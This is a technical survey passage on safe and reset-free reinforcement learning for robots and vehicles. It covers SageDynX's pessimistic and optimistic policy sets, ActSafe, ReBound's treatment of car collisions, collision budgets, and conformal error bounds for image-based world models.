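In SageDynX, a safe policy has to keep every constraint for H steps and finish in the safe set, whatever the noise does. Prajapat and colleagues define three sets of such policies:

- The pessimistic set contains the policies that are safe under every plausible function.
- The true set contains the policies that are safe under the real dynamics.
- The optimistic set contains the policies that are safe under at least one plausible function.

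If the real dynamics are among the plausible functions, each set contains the one before it. A policy that is safe under every plausible function is then safe under the real dynamics, and a policy that is safe under the real dynamics is safe under at least one plausible function.

Suppose the state x is a single number that must stay between −1 and 1, and an action u changes it to x′ = x + au. The true value of a is 1, but the agent doesn't know this. Starting from x = 0, the agent takes action u and then −u, which returns the state to 0 whatever a is. The table shows the largest u in each set.

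| Set | a between 0.8 and 1.2 | a between 0.95 and 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| True | 1 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 1.25 | 1.05 |

If the reward equals u, staying safe at first reduces the agent's reward by 0.17, because it has to stop at 0.83 when 1 would have been safe. Better data cut this loss to 0.05. But exploration and safety conflict here, because the agent can collect those data only with plans that are already in the pessimistic set.

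No finite amount of data closes the gap completely, so Prajapat and colleagues compare the agent only with policies that stay at least ε away from every limit. With ε = 0.1 and the better data, the optimistic set ends at 0.9/0.95 = 0.947, just below the pessimistic limit of 0.952. The agent can then use every plan that might keep that margin, so it has no reason to explore further.

### Why every exploratory plan yields information

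To learn, the agent should visit states where its model is uncertain. But it can't steer precisely to a chosen state without knowing the dynamics. An earlier method by some of the same researchers avoided this problem by assuming the dynamics were known exactly and learning only the constraints.

SageDynX uses two uncertainty thresholds, ε_c and a higher one, ε_d. A measurement counts as informative if the uncertainty at the measured point is at least ε_c. The planner looks for a plan that is safe under every plausible function and that, under at least one of them, passes through a state with uncertainty of at least ε_d.

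If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent gets near the uncertain state. Uncertainty changes only gradually between neighbouring states, so it is still at least ε_c where the agent ends up. If the real path drifts away, the model's uncertainty must have been at least ε_c somewhere along that path, because a more accurate model would have predicted it more closely.

For this argument to work, ε_d has to be large enough:

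ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η̃)[1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹]

H is the full planning horizon, including extra steps for moving within the safe set. L bounds how much one step can magnify the distance between two states, and L_w bounds how quickly the uncertainty changes from one state to another. If there is no noise and L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and ε_c = 0.01, the formula reduces to 0.01 × 1.1ᴴ. The table also shows a more stable and a less stable system.

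| L | ε_d at horizon 10 | ε_d at horizon 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| 1.1 | 0.036 | 1.19 |

The paper's main text states a version that uses only powers of L, which would give 0.02 and 0.04 for L = 1. The proof in the appendix requires the larger values.

A longer plan lets the agent travel further from the safe set, but it also leaves more uncertainty that the planner can ignore. The effect on the safety margin is much worse. Without noise, and if the policy's actions don't change faster than the state, the proof requires

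ε > 4ε_d[1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹]

For L = 1, the margin ε is 1.65 at horizon 10 and about 115 at horizon 30. A margin of 1.65 is already useless when the state has to stay between −1 and 1, since no policy can keep that far from both limits. Reducing ε to 0.1 requires an ε_c of about 0.0006 at horizon 10 and 0.000009 at horizon 30. The bound on the number of exploratory plans grows at least as fast as 1/ε_c², so it is roughly 4,800 times larger at the longer horizon, before counting other factors. The theory shows that enough exploration is possible in finite time, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of that time.

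### Exploring only where it could raise the reward

Prajapat and colleagues first describe an algorithm that only explores. It carries out one informative plan after another and stops when no safe plan leads to an informative state. This teaches the agent about every kind of safe plan, including many that it will never need. SageDynX stops earlier by repeating these steps:

1. Find the highest reward that any policy in the optimistic set, with margin ε, could earn under any plausible function.
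2. Find the best policy in the pessimistic set, scoring each one by its predicted reward minus a deduction for uncertainty.
3. If the two scores are close enough, return to the safe set, stop exploring and use the policy from step 2.
4. Otherwise, find a plan in the pessimistic set that starts from the current state and passes through an informative one, preferably near the path from step 1.
5. Follow the plan until it has produced an informative measurement, update the model, and start again from the state reached.

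If the agent finds no informative state within reach in step 4, it follows its previous plan back to the safe set and searches from there. Prajapat and colleagues say this typically doesn't happen in practice.

The deduction in step 2 makes the score a lower limit on the real reward:

deduction = L_r × (sum over steps h of the plan of [w₀ + Lw₁ + … + Lʰw_h])

L_r is an upper limit on how quickly the reward changes with the state, and w₀, w₁ and so on are the uncertainties along the predicted path. If L and L_r are 1 and the uncertainty is 0.02 everywhere, the deduction is 1.1 for a 10-step plan and 9.3 for a 30-step plan.

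Suppose the optimistic score is 100, the pessimistic score is 70, and the stopping test allows a gap of 10. The agent explores near the optimistic path, which raises the pessimistic score if the path is as good as predicted and lowers the optimistic score if it isn't. Once the scores reach 90 and 82, the gap is 8 and the agent stops, even if it still knows very little about the rest of the state space.

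The agent has to be optimistic about safety as well as reward. Suppose it knows that routes A and B are safe, and that A earns 5 and B earns 3. Route C, which lies beyond B, would earn 10, but the agent can't yet prove that C is safe. An agent that only compares rewards among its known safe routes stays on A and never collects the data it needs to prove that C is safe. In SageDynX, C belongs to the optimistic set, so the gap between 10 and 5 keeps the agent exploring.

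Every plan ends in the safe set, but the agent doesn't have to return there between plans. It normally replans as soon as it has learned something. The rest of the old plan remains available as a way back, so recursive feasibility holds. Unlike in SafeMPC, a model update can't invalidate the old plan, because the set of plausible functions never grows.

### What the theorems assume and guarantee

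Theorem 1 covers the algorithm that only explores. Besides limited noise, it needs four assumptions:

1. Each component of the dynamics is smooth enough for the kernel, and the designer knows a limit B on how complicated it can be.
2. The dynamics, the model's uncertainty, the reward and all policies change at a limited rate.
3. The agent starts in a known safe set. A known controller keeps it there, with a margin of ε, under every plausible function. The set never shrinks as the agent learns, and the agent can move between any two states in it within a fixed number of steps, leaving noise aside.
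4. The product β_nγ_n grows more slowly than n, where n counts the model updates, β_n sets the width of the intervals, and γ_n is the maximum information gain.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run, the agent never breaks a constraint and stops after at most n\* plans. Here n\* is the largest number that satisfies

n\*/(β_{n\*}γ_{n\*}) ≤ C/ε_c²

where C depends on the horizon and the noise. By then, the pessimistic set includes every policy that keeps the margin ε under the real dynamics and that the agent could reach by gradually changing policies it already knows to be safe. The agent may need a few extra steps to get to the state where such a policy starts.

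Theorem 2 covers SageDynX itself and adds a fifth assumption, that the model is already accurate to within ε_c everywhere in the safe set. The stopping test considers plans that start anywhere in the safe set, so the agent must be able to travel accurately to the chosen starting point. Under all five assumptions, and with the same probability, every planning problem has a solution, the agent never breaks a constraint, and it stops exploring after at most n\* updates. Its final policy's reward over the horizon is at most a constant times ε below that of the best policy that keeps the margin and that the agent could reach gradually.

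SageDynX's Assumption 3 handles sink states more convincingly than NeoRL's assumption about noise. The environment may contain traps, as long as there is one region where the agent certainly isn't trapped, and SageDynX uses only plans that lead back to that region.

For the squared exponential kernel and n_x state variables, the number of samples SageDynX needs is of order

(1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2n_x)

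Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm, of order (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(n_x/2), using a simple case where the next state depends only on the action. With four state variables, ε = 0.1 and all constants left out, the upper bound is about 79,000 and the lower bound is about 530. The gap is wider for Matérn kernels. When L is above 1, the constants in the upper bound also grow exponentially with the horizon.

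### What exploring first costs

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path in wind and on a simulated car that had to follow an oval track. They ran each task with ten random seeds and compared SageDynX with two methods that didn't use resets. One planned using only the initial data, and the other explored for a fixed time before it began to pursue reward.

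| | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 4 |
| Time step | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Planning horizon (31 steps) | 3.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Exploration stage of the two-stage method | 500 steps (50 seconds) | 1,000 steps (60 seconds) |

Regret was the distance between the agent's position and that of an agent that knew the dynamics. In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the comparison methods and broke no constraints. Computing one plan for the car took an average of 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, within the car's time step of 60 milliseconds.

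The method that never learned shows how safety can limit performance when data are scarce. Under this method, the drone soon failed to follow its path accurately. In a third test, with a pendulum, the method avoided high speeds because it couldn't rule out breaking a limit, and it strayed far from the best path. SageDynX used the same kind of safety rule, but collecting data made its plans less cautious.

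The two-stage method learned, but it spent the equivalent of a full lap of the heart or two laps of the track without trying to follow the path. Those steps still count toward the agent's lifetime score. If a car is 5 metres off course for 1,000 steps and then drives perfectly for another 1,000, its average distance from the course is 2.5 metres. If it is 5 metres off for only 100 of the 2,000 steps, the average is 0.25 metres. SageDynX also left the best path at first to gather data, but soon returned to it.

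Part of the two-stage method's regret may come from its setup. Prajapat and colleagues fixed the length of its exploration stage in advance and describe the exploration as random, so a shorter or better-directed stage could have reduced that regret. All the methods tested were planners, so the experiments don't show that a policy would have done worse.

The tested version also lacks some of the protection in the theory. For the drone and the car, it checked each plan against only 15 functions drawn from the model. The experiments omitted the tighter constraints that the theory then requires to cover plausible functions missing from the sample, and they used fixed action sequences without feedback. Zero violations in ten runs is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter of runs.

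### Safe policies the agent never finds

SageDynX needs a safe set before it starts. Prajapat and colleagues suggest drawing several functions from the model and computing a controller that stabilises all of them around a resting point. For the drone, any state close to standstill counted as safe, so every plan had to end at low speed. That is reasonable for a drone in open air, but not for an aircraft that needs speed to stay up.

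The agent cannot reach some safe policies, however long it explores. Suppose a car can stop before a ditch if it approaches slowly, and can jump across if it approaches very fast, but falls in at any speed in between. An agent that starts slowly and makes gradual changes would have to pass through the dangerous speeds, so it never learns to jump. The optimality guarantee does not compare the agent with such policies, so the agent can satisfy it while earning far less reward than the best safe policy.

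The limit on noise can also make the agent too cautious. Each plan has to stay safe under the largest disturbance the limit allows at every step, even if disturbances that large almost never occur. The margin ε also can't be smaller than some multiple of the noise limit. Prajapat and colleagues suggest replacing the limit with a probability distribution, but that would weaken the safety guarantee.

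SageDynX guarantees safety for the entire run, but it guarantees near-optimal reward only over H steps. An agent with a horizon of 30 steps can therefore count as nearly optimal even if it misses a detour that lowers reward for 40 steps and then raises it forever. SageDynX has no terminal value function to account for reward beyond the horizon. Its theory bounds how long exploration can last but, unlike NeoRL's, doesn't bound how much reward the agent loses while learning.

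### Safe exploration that relies on resets

The two-stage method resembles *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm for agents that are reset before each episode. ActSafe aims to keep the expected total cost of every episode below a limit. The agent starts with policies known to meet this limit. It then considers only policies that would meet the limit even under the worst plausible dynamics, and chooses the one whose path has the most model uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

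For the Gaussian process version of ActSafe, As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit and that the final policy is nearly optimal among the policies that gradual expansion can reach. In tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole, the agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pole up. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, while a version that planned with the model's mean prediction and an exploration method with no safety rule both did. However, both ended up with more reward than ActSafe because ActSafe is pessimistic.

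For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of world models and trains a policy inside them. The agent first collects 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, it exceeded the cost limit much less than the comparison methods, although one of them earned slightly more reward. The warm-up is less than 5% of the data, but unsafe behaviour during it could permanently disable a robot that nobody can rescue.

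ActSafe assumes that a reset is always available after an episode, which isn't true of every machine. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, give the example of a chemical reactor that operators can reset only before an irreversible reaction begins. Their method learns at the same time how the system moves, how likely it is to be safe, and how likely it is to end where a reset is possible. It tries a new control only if both probabilities are high enough. The method resembles SageDynX, which requires every plan to end in the safe set, but it relies on an outside mechanism to then return the system to the start. It also learns the dynamics without pursuing any reward.

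### Learning on a real car

The most recent of these methods drops the separate exploration stage but still works in episodes. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample several possible dynamics functions from the model and look for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets the cost limit under all of them. They also require the policy's path to contain a minimum amount of model uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, and exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

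On a simulated pendulum, the method reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, one that first explored for three episodes and one that first explored for five. This agrees with the drone and car results, although Vignola and colleagues used only five seeds.

They prove that, with enough samples from a Gaussian process, at least one sample is close to the real dynamics with high probability, so a slightly tightened limit that holds for all the samples also holds in reality. The number required can be large:

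samples ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n_x[B²/2 + φ]))

φ is never negative and grows as the required closeness increases. With four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives at least 13,700 samples even if φ is 0. The simulations with Gaussian processes used 30 samples and remained safe, so the formula is probably very cautious, but the proof doesn't cover so few samples. SageDynX's use of 15 samples depends on similar reasoning.

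The guarantee is also weaker than SageDynX's, because it limits the expected total cost, while SageDynX has to keep its constraints at every step. With a limit of 15, a policy whose total cost is 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 1,400 in the other has an average of 14 and counts as safe.

Vignola and colleagues then tested their approach on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres to reach a target. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. To compensate for the delays, the agent used a short history of measurements and actions, totalling 45 numbers. That is a lot for a Gaussian process, so they used an ensemble of five neural networks instead, to which the proofs don't apply.

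The agent started with 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving, collected with a safe but mediocre policy. It then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three seeds. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit that allowed the car to touch the tyres lightly. The car earned more reward than with the original policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

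During each episode, the car followed a trained policy without planning. Real hardware can therefore improve its behaviour under a cost limit without planning each action, at least when it starts with safe data and some contact is acceptable. But Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively requires manual resets, and they leave learning without episodes to future work.

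## A small racing car that recovers from its own collisions

Somebody had to reposition Vignola and colleagues' remote-controlled car between learning episodes. A car that can drive itself away from a wall doesn't need that help. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Agile Driving*, Honda and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast on a slippery indoor track. Whenever it hit the wall, a fixed controller drove it clear and learning continued. The paper appeared in April, and an October revision calls the method ReBound.

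Unlike the simulated car in the SageDynX experiments, the car in ReBound has no hard constraint against collisions. It crashes repeatedly while it learns, and each crash lowers its expected reward by an amount that depends on how the algorithm updates its value estimates.

### Planning three steps ahead

ReBound builds on TD-MPC2, a planner that searches in a learned representation. TD-MPC2's predecessor, introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022), already combined short plans with a learned terminal value. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made the method more stable and ran it on 104 simulated tasks with the same settings. It outperformed SAC and a version of Dreamer in all four families of tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but describes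 its reliability in deployment as an open problem.

TD-MPC2 has five parts:

- An encoder compresses the observation into a latent state, which is a list of 512 numbers in the standard version.
- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- A reward network predicts the reward for that step.
- An ensemble of five value networks estimates the discounted reward from a latent state and action onward.
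- A policy network proposes actions that the value networks rate highly.

TD-MPC2 trains its latent state only to predict later latent states, rewards and values. It doesn't reconstruct the original observation, so the latent state can leave out details that don't affect control.

TD-MPC2 chooses each action by running MPPI on latent states. It tries 512 three-action sequences, including 24 proposed by the policy, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a terminal value from the value networks. It then takes a weighted average of the 64 best sequences to update the search. Six rounds of this take 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 model predictions per action, compared with 14.4 million for LiSP.

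With such short plans, the planner relies mostly on the value networks. At γ = 0.99, 97% of the discounted value of a steady reward lies beyond three steps. Honda and Hosogaya kept TD-MPC2's default settings, and the car makes 50 decisions a second, so each three-step plan covers 0.06 seconds. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 18 centimetres in that time. The planner can avoid a wall further away only if the value networks have learned to assign low values to states that lead towards it.

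What an agent learns depends on how training treats a crash. The original TD-MPC2 experiments offer little guidance on this, because every task ran for a fixed number of steps and nothing the robot did could end it early.

### How the car gets away from the wall

The track is a loop enclosed by flexible hoses, and the car has aluminium bumpers at both ends. When a laser scanner detects a collision, an MPPI controller overrides the learned controller and drives the car back to a state from which it can continue. The idea of a separate reset policy goes back to *Leave no Trace*, but the car's reset controller is programmed in advance and takes over only after a collision.

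The recovery controller plans with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a car's motion that ignores tyre slip. Honda and Hosogaya set the controller's temperature very low, which makes its choices more random. The car then resumes from varied positions and steering angles, so it collects more varied data than if it always restarted the same way.

The car does all its computing onboard. Its small computer can't update the networks while the car is driving, so the car stops after each episode to learn. Stopping is harmless for a car on a floor but would not work for an aircraft in flight.

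At each step, the reward in the April experiments is

reward = speed − |speed| × (1 during a collision, otherwise 0)

A car pressing forwards into the wall gets a reward of 0, because the penalty only cancels the reward for speed. A crash must therefore lower the expected return mostly through the reward lost afterwards.

### Carrying value across the recovery

Suppose an action at step 0 causes a crash, and the recovery controller hands the car back to the learned controller at step k. The return from step 0 is the usual discounted sum, which splits at step k:

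return = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁) + γᵏ(rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …)

The first bracket is the discounted reward up to the handover, R. The second is the return from the state in which the learned controller takes over again, so that state's estimated value V(sₖ) can replace it. The target for the value update is then

target = R + γᵏV(sₖ)

This is a semi-Markov update, in which one decision can last several time steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the general form for agents that choose between "options", which are behaviours that run until they finish. Their learning rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards R plus γᵏ times the value of the best option available at the end. An ordinary action lasts one step, so k = 1. ReBound applies this kind of update to a crash and the recovery that follows, treating them as one long action.

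There are two simpler ways to treat a crash. The usual one makes it a terminal state, so the value of everything after it is 0. The other treats it like a time-out, an arbitrary break in the data, and uses the value of the next state as if the run had continued.

The time-out treatment makes sense when the break is arbitrary. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied agents that alternate between a forward policy and a reset policy. If the agent gives every switch a value of 0, a state looks worse just because the agent often switches there. Each policy's values then depend on what the other does. Patil and colleagues avoid this by still counting the value expected after a switch. A collision is different because recovering from it takes time.

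### What a crash costs

Suppose driving freely earns 0.26 per step, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 26. A recovery takes 38 steps, or 0.76 seconds, and earns nothing. With the semi-Markov update, the value just before an unavoidable crash is therefore 0.99³⁸ × 26 ≈ 17.7.

| Treatment of the crash | Value just before the crash | Price of the crash | Highest acceptable crash risk for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
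| Terminal state | 0 | 26 | 3.8% |
| Semi-Markov update | 17.7 | 8.3 | 12% |
| Time-out | 25.7 | 0.26 | Any |

The last column gives the highest crash risk the agent would accept to take a faster cornering line that adds 1 to the return. With the terminal treatment, the limit is 3.8%. With the semi-Markov update, it is three times as high. With the time-out treatment, the agent would take the faster line even if a crash were certain, as long as the value network gave the state after the crash a value as high as that of free driving.

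The semi-Markov estimate of the loss from a crash is also much less sensitive to the discount factor. If γ rises to 0.999, free driving has a value of 260, and treating a crash as terminal counts all of it as lost. The semi-Markov estimate rises only from 8.3 to 9.7. As γ approaches 1, it approaches 38 × 0.26 = 9.9, the reward the car actually loses during the recovery, while the terminal estimate grows without limit.

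The return also depends on how long the recovery takes. With the same reward and γ = 0.99, a crash that takes 5 steps to undo lowers the discounted return by 1.3, while one that takes 300 steps lowers it by 24.7. An agent can therefore learn that getting wedged in a corner is worse than brushing a straight wall. Treating every crash as terminal gives both the same value unless the designer adds a separate penalty.

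*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also helps explain why a terminal failure loses so much value. It shows that a discounted value consists mostly of a constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a smaller part that distinguishes good states from bad ones. In its three-state example with an average reward of 1, the values range from 3.9 to 6.2 at γ = 0.8 and from 99 to 101 at γ = 0.99. The difference between the best and worst states stays close to 2, but a terminal failure at γ = 0.99 would reduce the value by about 100.

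Naik and colleagues remove this constant by subtracting the average reward from every reward, which also helped in tests by Wan and colleagues. This would require care in the car example, because free driving would then have a value of about 0, the same as a terminal state, and a crash would lose only the 0.26 from that step. With the semi-Markov update, every step of the recovery would count as −0.26, and the loss from the crash would again be 8.3.

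### Simulation and the real track gave different winners

In the April experiments, Honda and Hosogaya compared TD-MPC2 with two policy-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and with plain MPPI, which doesn't learn. Training lasted up to 200 episodes. Each episode ended after 500 steps (10 seconds) or at a collision, so training included at most 33 minutes of driving, not counting recoveries.

They also tried residual learning, in which the learned controller adds a correction to the MPPI controller's command instead of producing the whole command.

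| Method | In simulation | On the real track |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Improved little | Drove aggressively and kept hitting the wall in corners |
| SAC | Beat plain MPPI after about 100 episodes | Ended up barely moving or rocking back and forth |
| SAC with residual learning | Highest and steadiest reward at the end | Did not beat plain MPPI |
| TD-MPC2 | Beat plain MPPI, with large swings between episodes | The only method to beat plain MPPI consistently |

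After training, the real car drove steadily along the inside of the track with TD-MPC2 and never touched the boundary. With plain MPPI, it occasionally hit the boundary, and its reward was clearly lower and more variable. Honda and Hosogaya describe the real car's collisions only in words and give no crash rate. The reward combines speed and collisions, so it is impossible to tell how much of TD-MPC2's lead came from each.

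The researchers trained each learned method only once on the real track. A single run can show that a method can learn the task, but not how often it will. SAC's failure could be partly bad luck.

SAC apparently got stuck in behaviour that avoided the wall before it had learned to steer around the track. An excessive penalty for crashing can't explain this caution. Even if a crash counts as terminal, a car that drives forwards for two seconds and then crashes earns more than one that stands still, which earns 0.

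Honda and Hosogaya suggest two reasons why TD-MPC2 did better, though no experiment tests either one separately. First, SAC learns values from its own later estimates, which sensor noise and delays could distort, whereas TD-MPC2 also learns a model. But TD-MPC2's value networks learn from their own later estimates too, and they supply nearly all of a plan's score. Second, the learned model sometimes predicts more reward than the car will get, which makes the car try things that SAC avoids. NeoRL produces the same effect on purpose, and the swings in TD-MPC2's reward are consistent with this explanation.

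The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because TD-MPC2 differs from SAC in its model, latent state and value networks as well as in its search. Driving the trained car with TD-MPC2's policy network alone would show how much the search adds. The April results don't show that the semi-Markov update helps, because they compare learning algorithms, not ways of treating a crash.

Residual learning probably failed on the real track because it kept the car close to what MPPI would have done. That helps when MPPI drives well, as it did in simulation. MPPI drove worse on the real track, and the learned corrections were not enough to make up for it.

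### Why planning without learning did poorly

Honda and Hosogaya attribute plain MPPI's collisions to its model, which does not account for slip. The planner therefore predicts that the car will turn and brake as commanded, while the real car keeps sliding.

The settings suggest that MPPI's short planning horizon was a second cause. Its plans covered ten steps of 10 milliseconds, or a tenth of a second, in which the car travels at most 30 centimetres. With the friction that Honda and Hosogaya used in their simulator, a car going 3 metres per second needs about 1.2 seconds and 1.8 metres to stop. Even with a perfect model, the planner would have predicted a collision with a wall far too late to stop. Williams and colleagues drove a larger car around a dirt track with MPPI and planned 2.5 seconds ahead.

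TD-MPC2's plans were even shorter, but they ended in a learned value that could reflect a wall beyond the plan. So learning may have helped the car mainly through the terminal value, the dynamics model, or both. Testing an MPPI planner with the old model and a learned terminal value, or one with a longer horizon, would help separate these effects.

The result is therefore evidence against planning with a wrong model and a short horizon, not against planning in general. The same simple planner could still get the car away from the wall, which requires much less accuracy than fast cornering.

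### Learning more from a collision

Resetting a robot after every collision also prevents it from practising where it failed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, tested this on robots that learn to drive to a target among obstacles. They gave each episode a collision budget K. After a collision, the robot stays where it is and tries again. The simulator resets it only at the Kth collision, when it reaches the target, or when time runs out.

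Unlike ReBound, their method has no recovery controller, and it treats every collision as terminal in the value update. It also leaves out the first collision-free step after each collision, so that the value of later driving doesn't affect the value of the crashed state. This suits their goal, because any collision in the final test counts as failure. If a car is meant to keep driving after a crash, its values should include what happens next.

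With SAC and ten random seeds, replacing an immediate reset with a budget of two collisions raised the success rate from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. The larger benefit was faster learning, as the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 37% fewer training steps. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a second simulator.

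Allowing more collisions did not always help. With a budget of 50 collisions, the robots did worse than with immediate resets throughout training. They often got stuck against an obstacle and repeated almost the same action, which filled the training data with near-copies of one mistake. Wang and colleagues then discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees. This removed 94% of the recorded collisions at a budget of 50 and made the final success rate depend much less on the budget.

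Experience after a collision is therefore useful as long as it is varied. ReBound's controller supplies some of that variety by moving the car away from the wall and restarting it in different positions. Wang and colleagues also tried their policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The robots trained with a budget of two reached their targets in cluttered rooms where those trained with immediate resets collided or got stuck. However, these were demonstrations, without success rates over many trials.

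### When a price can replace a constraint

SafeMPC and SageDynX require a safe controller that can take over before anything goes wrong, while ReBound needs one that can take over afterwards. The two ideas are similar because, if the recovery controller can free the car from every state it might reach, the car never enters a sink state, however often it crashes. The builders also enforced a constraint, but they used bumpers, soft walls and a speed limit, so the learning algorithm didn't have to account for it.

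Hansen and colleagues warn that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot, without further safety checks, can end in catastrophe. They tested a more cautious planner that lowers a plan's score when the value networks' estimates differ. For a model trained on recorded data from 80 tasks, a small penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, while a penalty ten times larger cut it to 44.1. Such a penalty could make crashes less likely in unfamiliar states, but it wouldn't rule them out.

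Penalizing resets also gives uneven control over how often a robot fails. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100, a simulated humanoid trained with SAC went from 215 resets in 10,000 steps to 2, with almost no loss of reward. A two-legged walker trained with the same algorithm averaged 76 resets at the lower penalty and 198 at the higher one, with very large differences between runs. A designer who needs a particular failure rate would therefore have to measure it.

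Even a correct crash penalty doesn't protect against rare permanent damage. Suppose one crash in 1,000 breaks the car for good. In the earlier example, this raises the semi-Markov penalty for a crash only from 8.25 to 8.27, because discounting limits the loss from a permanent breakdown to 26. Yet a car that crashes 100 times while learning has almost a 10% chance of breaking. It also can't learn about this risk from its own experience, because the update needs a completed recovery and the first breakdown ends the run before the car recovers.

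Learning through collisions is therefore reasonable for machines that are light, slow and well protected, in a closed space with no people in it. A small indoor delivery robot or a legged robot that can reliably get up might qualify. If the racing car weighs 3 kilograms, it hits the wall with at most 13.5 joules of energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has more than 10,000 times as much energy and could seriously injure anyone it hits. A drone, a Hopper that can't stand up or a rover that nobody can reach needs a constraint that holds before the first failure.

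## Neural world models: error bounds from images and detection of change

SafeMPC and SageDynX get their guarantees from Gaussian processes, which are hard to use with camera images. Researchers often fit a separate Gaussian process to each state variable, as Vignola and colleagues do. Predicting the next colour image of 224 by 224 pixels this way would take 150,528 Gaussian processes, one for each number in the image. Kernels are also poor at comparing images, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while moving a cup to the edge of a table changes only a few.

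The amount of data is another obstacle. For the 200,000 steps of ActSafe's camera warm-up, the matrix K would have 40 billion entries and take up about 320 gigabytes. ActSafe instead uses an ensemble for the camera tasks, which may not be calibrated as the paper's proof requires.

An agent that relies on a neural model for years needs a bound on the model's errors and a way to detect when that bound no longer holds.

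### A model learned from images

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a planner that works with a compressed version of camera images. An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, 5 for the simplest task and 48 for the hardest. The state combines this list with its change since the previous image, which carries information about speed. As in TD-MPC2, a dynamics network predicts the next state, and the model never reconstructs the image.

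Both networks learn from recorded trajectories by reducing the squared error of five-step rollouts. With this objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same numbers, which would make the future perfectly predictable but the encoding useless. An extra training term prevents this by pushing the encoded images towards a Gaussian distribution, so that they have to differ.

Nath and colleagues first tested planning without safety constraints, in 200 episodes per task. They compared their method with three earlier world models (Le-WM, DINO-WM and PLDM) that used their standard planner.

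| Task | Success with the new model and planner | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher: a two-joint arm moves to a goal posture | 83.5% | 40.5% |
| Cube: an arm moves a cube it already holds | 91.5% | 69.0% |
| Rope: two arms stretch and move a rope | 93.8% | 25.0% |
| Push-T: a pusher moves a T-shaped block | 51.5% | 2.5% |

Training the model to predict one step ahead instead of several sharply reduced success on Reacher, to 24.5%. Success also fell, to 57%, when random sampling replaced the planner's gradient-based search.

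### From held-out errors to a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds a model's errors without assuming anything about the dynamics. It needs a set of the model's errors on held-out data.

Suppose nine such errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.30. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest, 0.11, and a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.30. Nine errors are too few to set a 95% limit, because the next error has a 10% chance of being the largest of the ten.

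In general, with n errors and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the error in place

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If this is more than n, the limit is infinite. SLS² applies the rule to errors in all state variables at once, measuring each error relative to the typical error size in its direction. This gives an ellipsoid that should contain the next error. To cover a plan of T steps with a total failure probability of δ, SLS² allows each step a failure probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10, each step is allowed 1%, and a finite limit requires at least 99 held-out errors.

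The main text of *Pixels to Proofs* describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix, calibration used the same expert recordings as training. If any transitions were in both sets, the measured errors would be too small.

SLS² uses the ellipsoids to calculate reachable sets, as SafeMPC does, and optimises the planned actions and the feedback corrections together. Another network, the constraint checker, gives each encoded image a score that is positive if the state looks safe. Nath and colleagues trained it on images labelled by the simulator. They then used conformal prediction on images of violations to set a threshold η, which allows for violations that the checker wrongly scores as safe. Every planned state must satisfy

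score ≥ η + τ

where τ is the most that prediction errors so far could have lowered the score. Suppose η = 0.2, each new error can lower the score by 0.1, and feedback halves the effect of earlier errors at every step. The planned score then has to be at least 0.3 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.375 after three.

The planner must also keep its reachable sets inside a region that contains 90% of the recorded states, so that it doesn't rely on the model where data are scarce.

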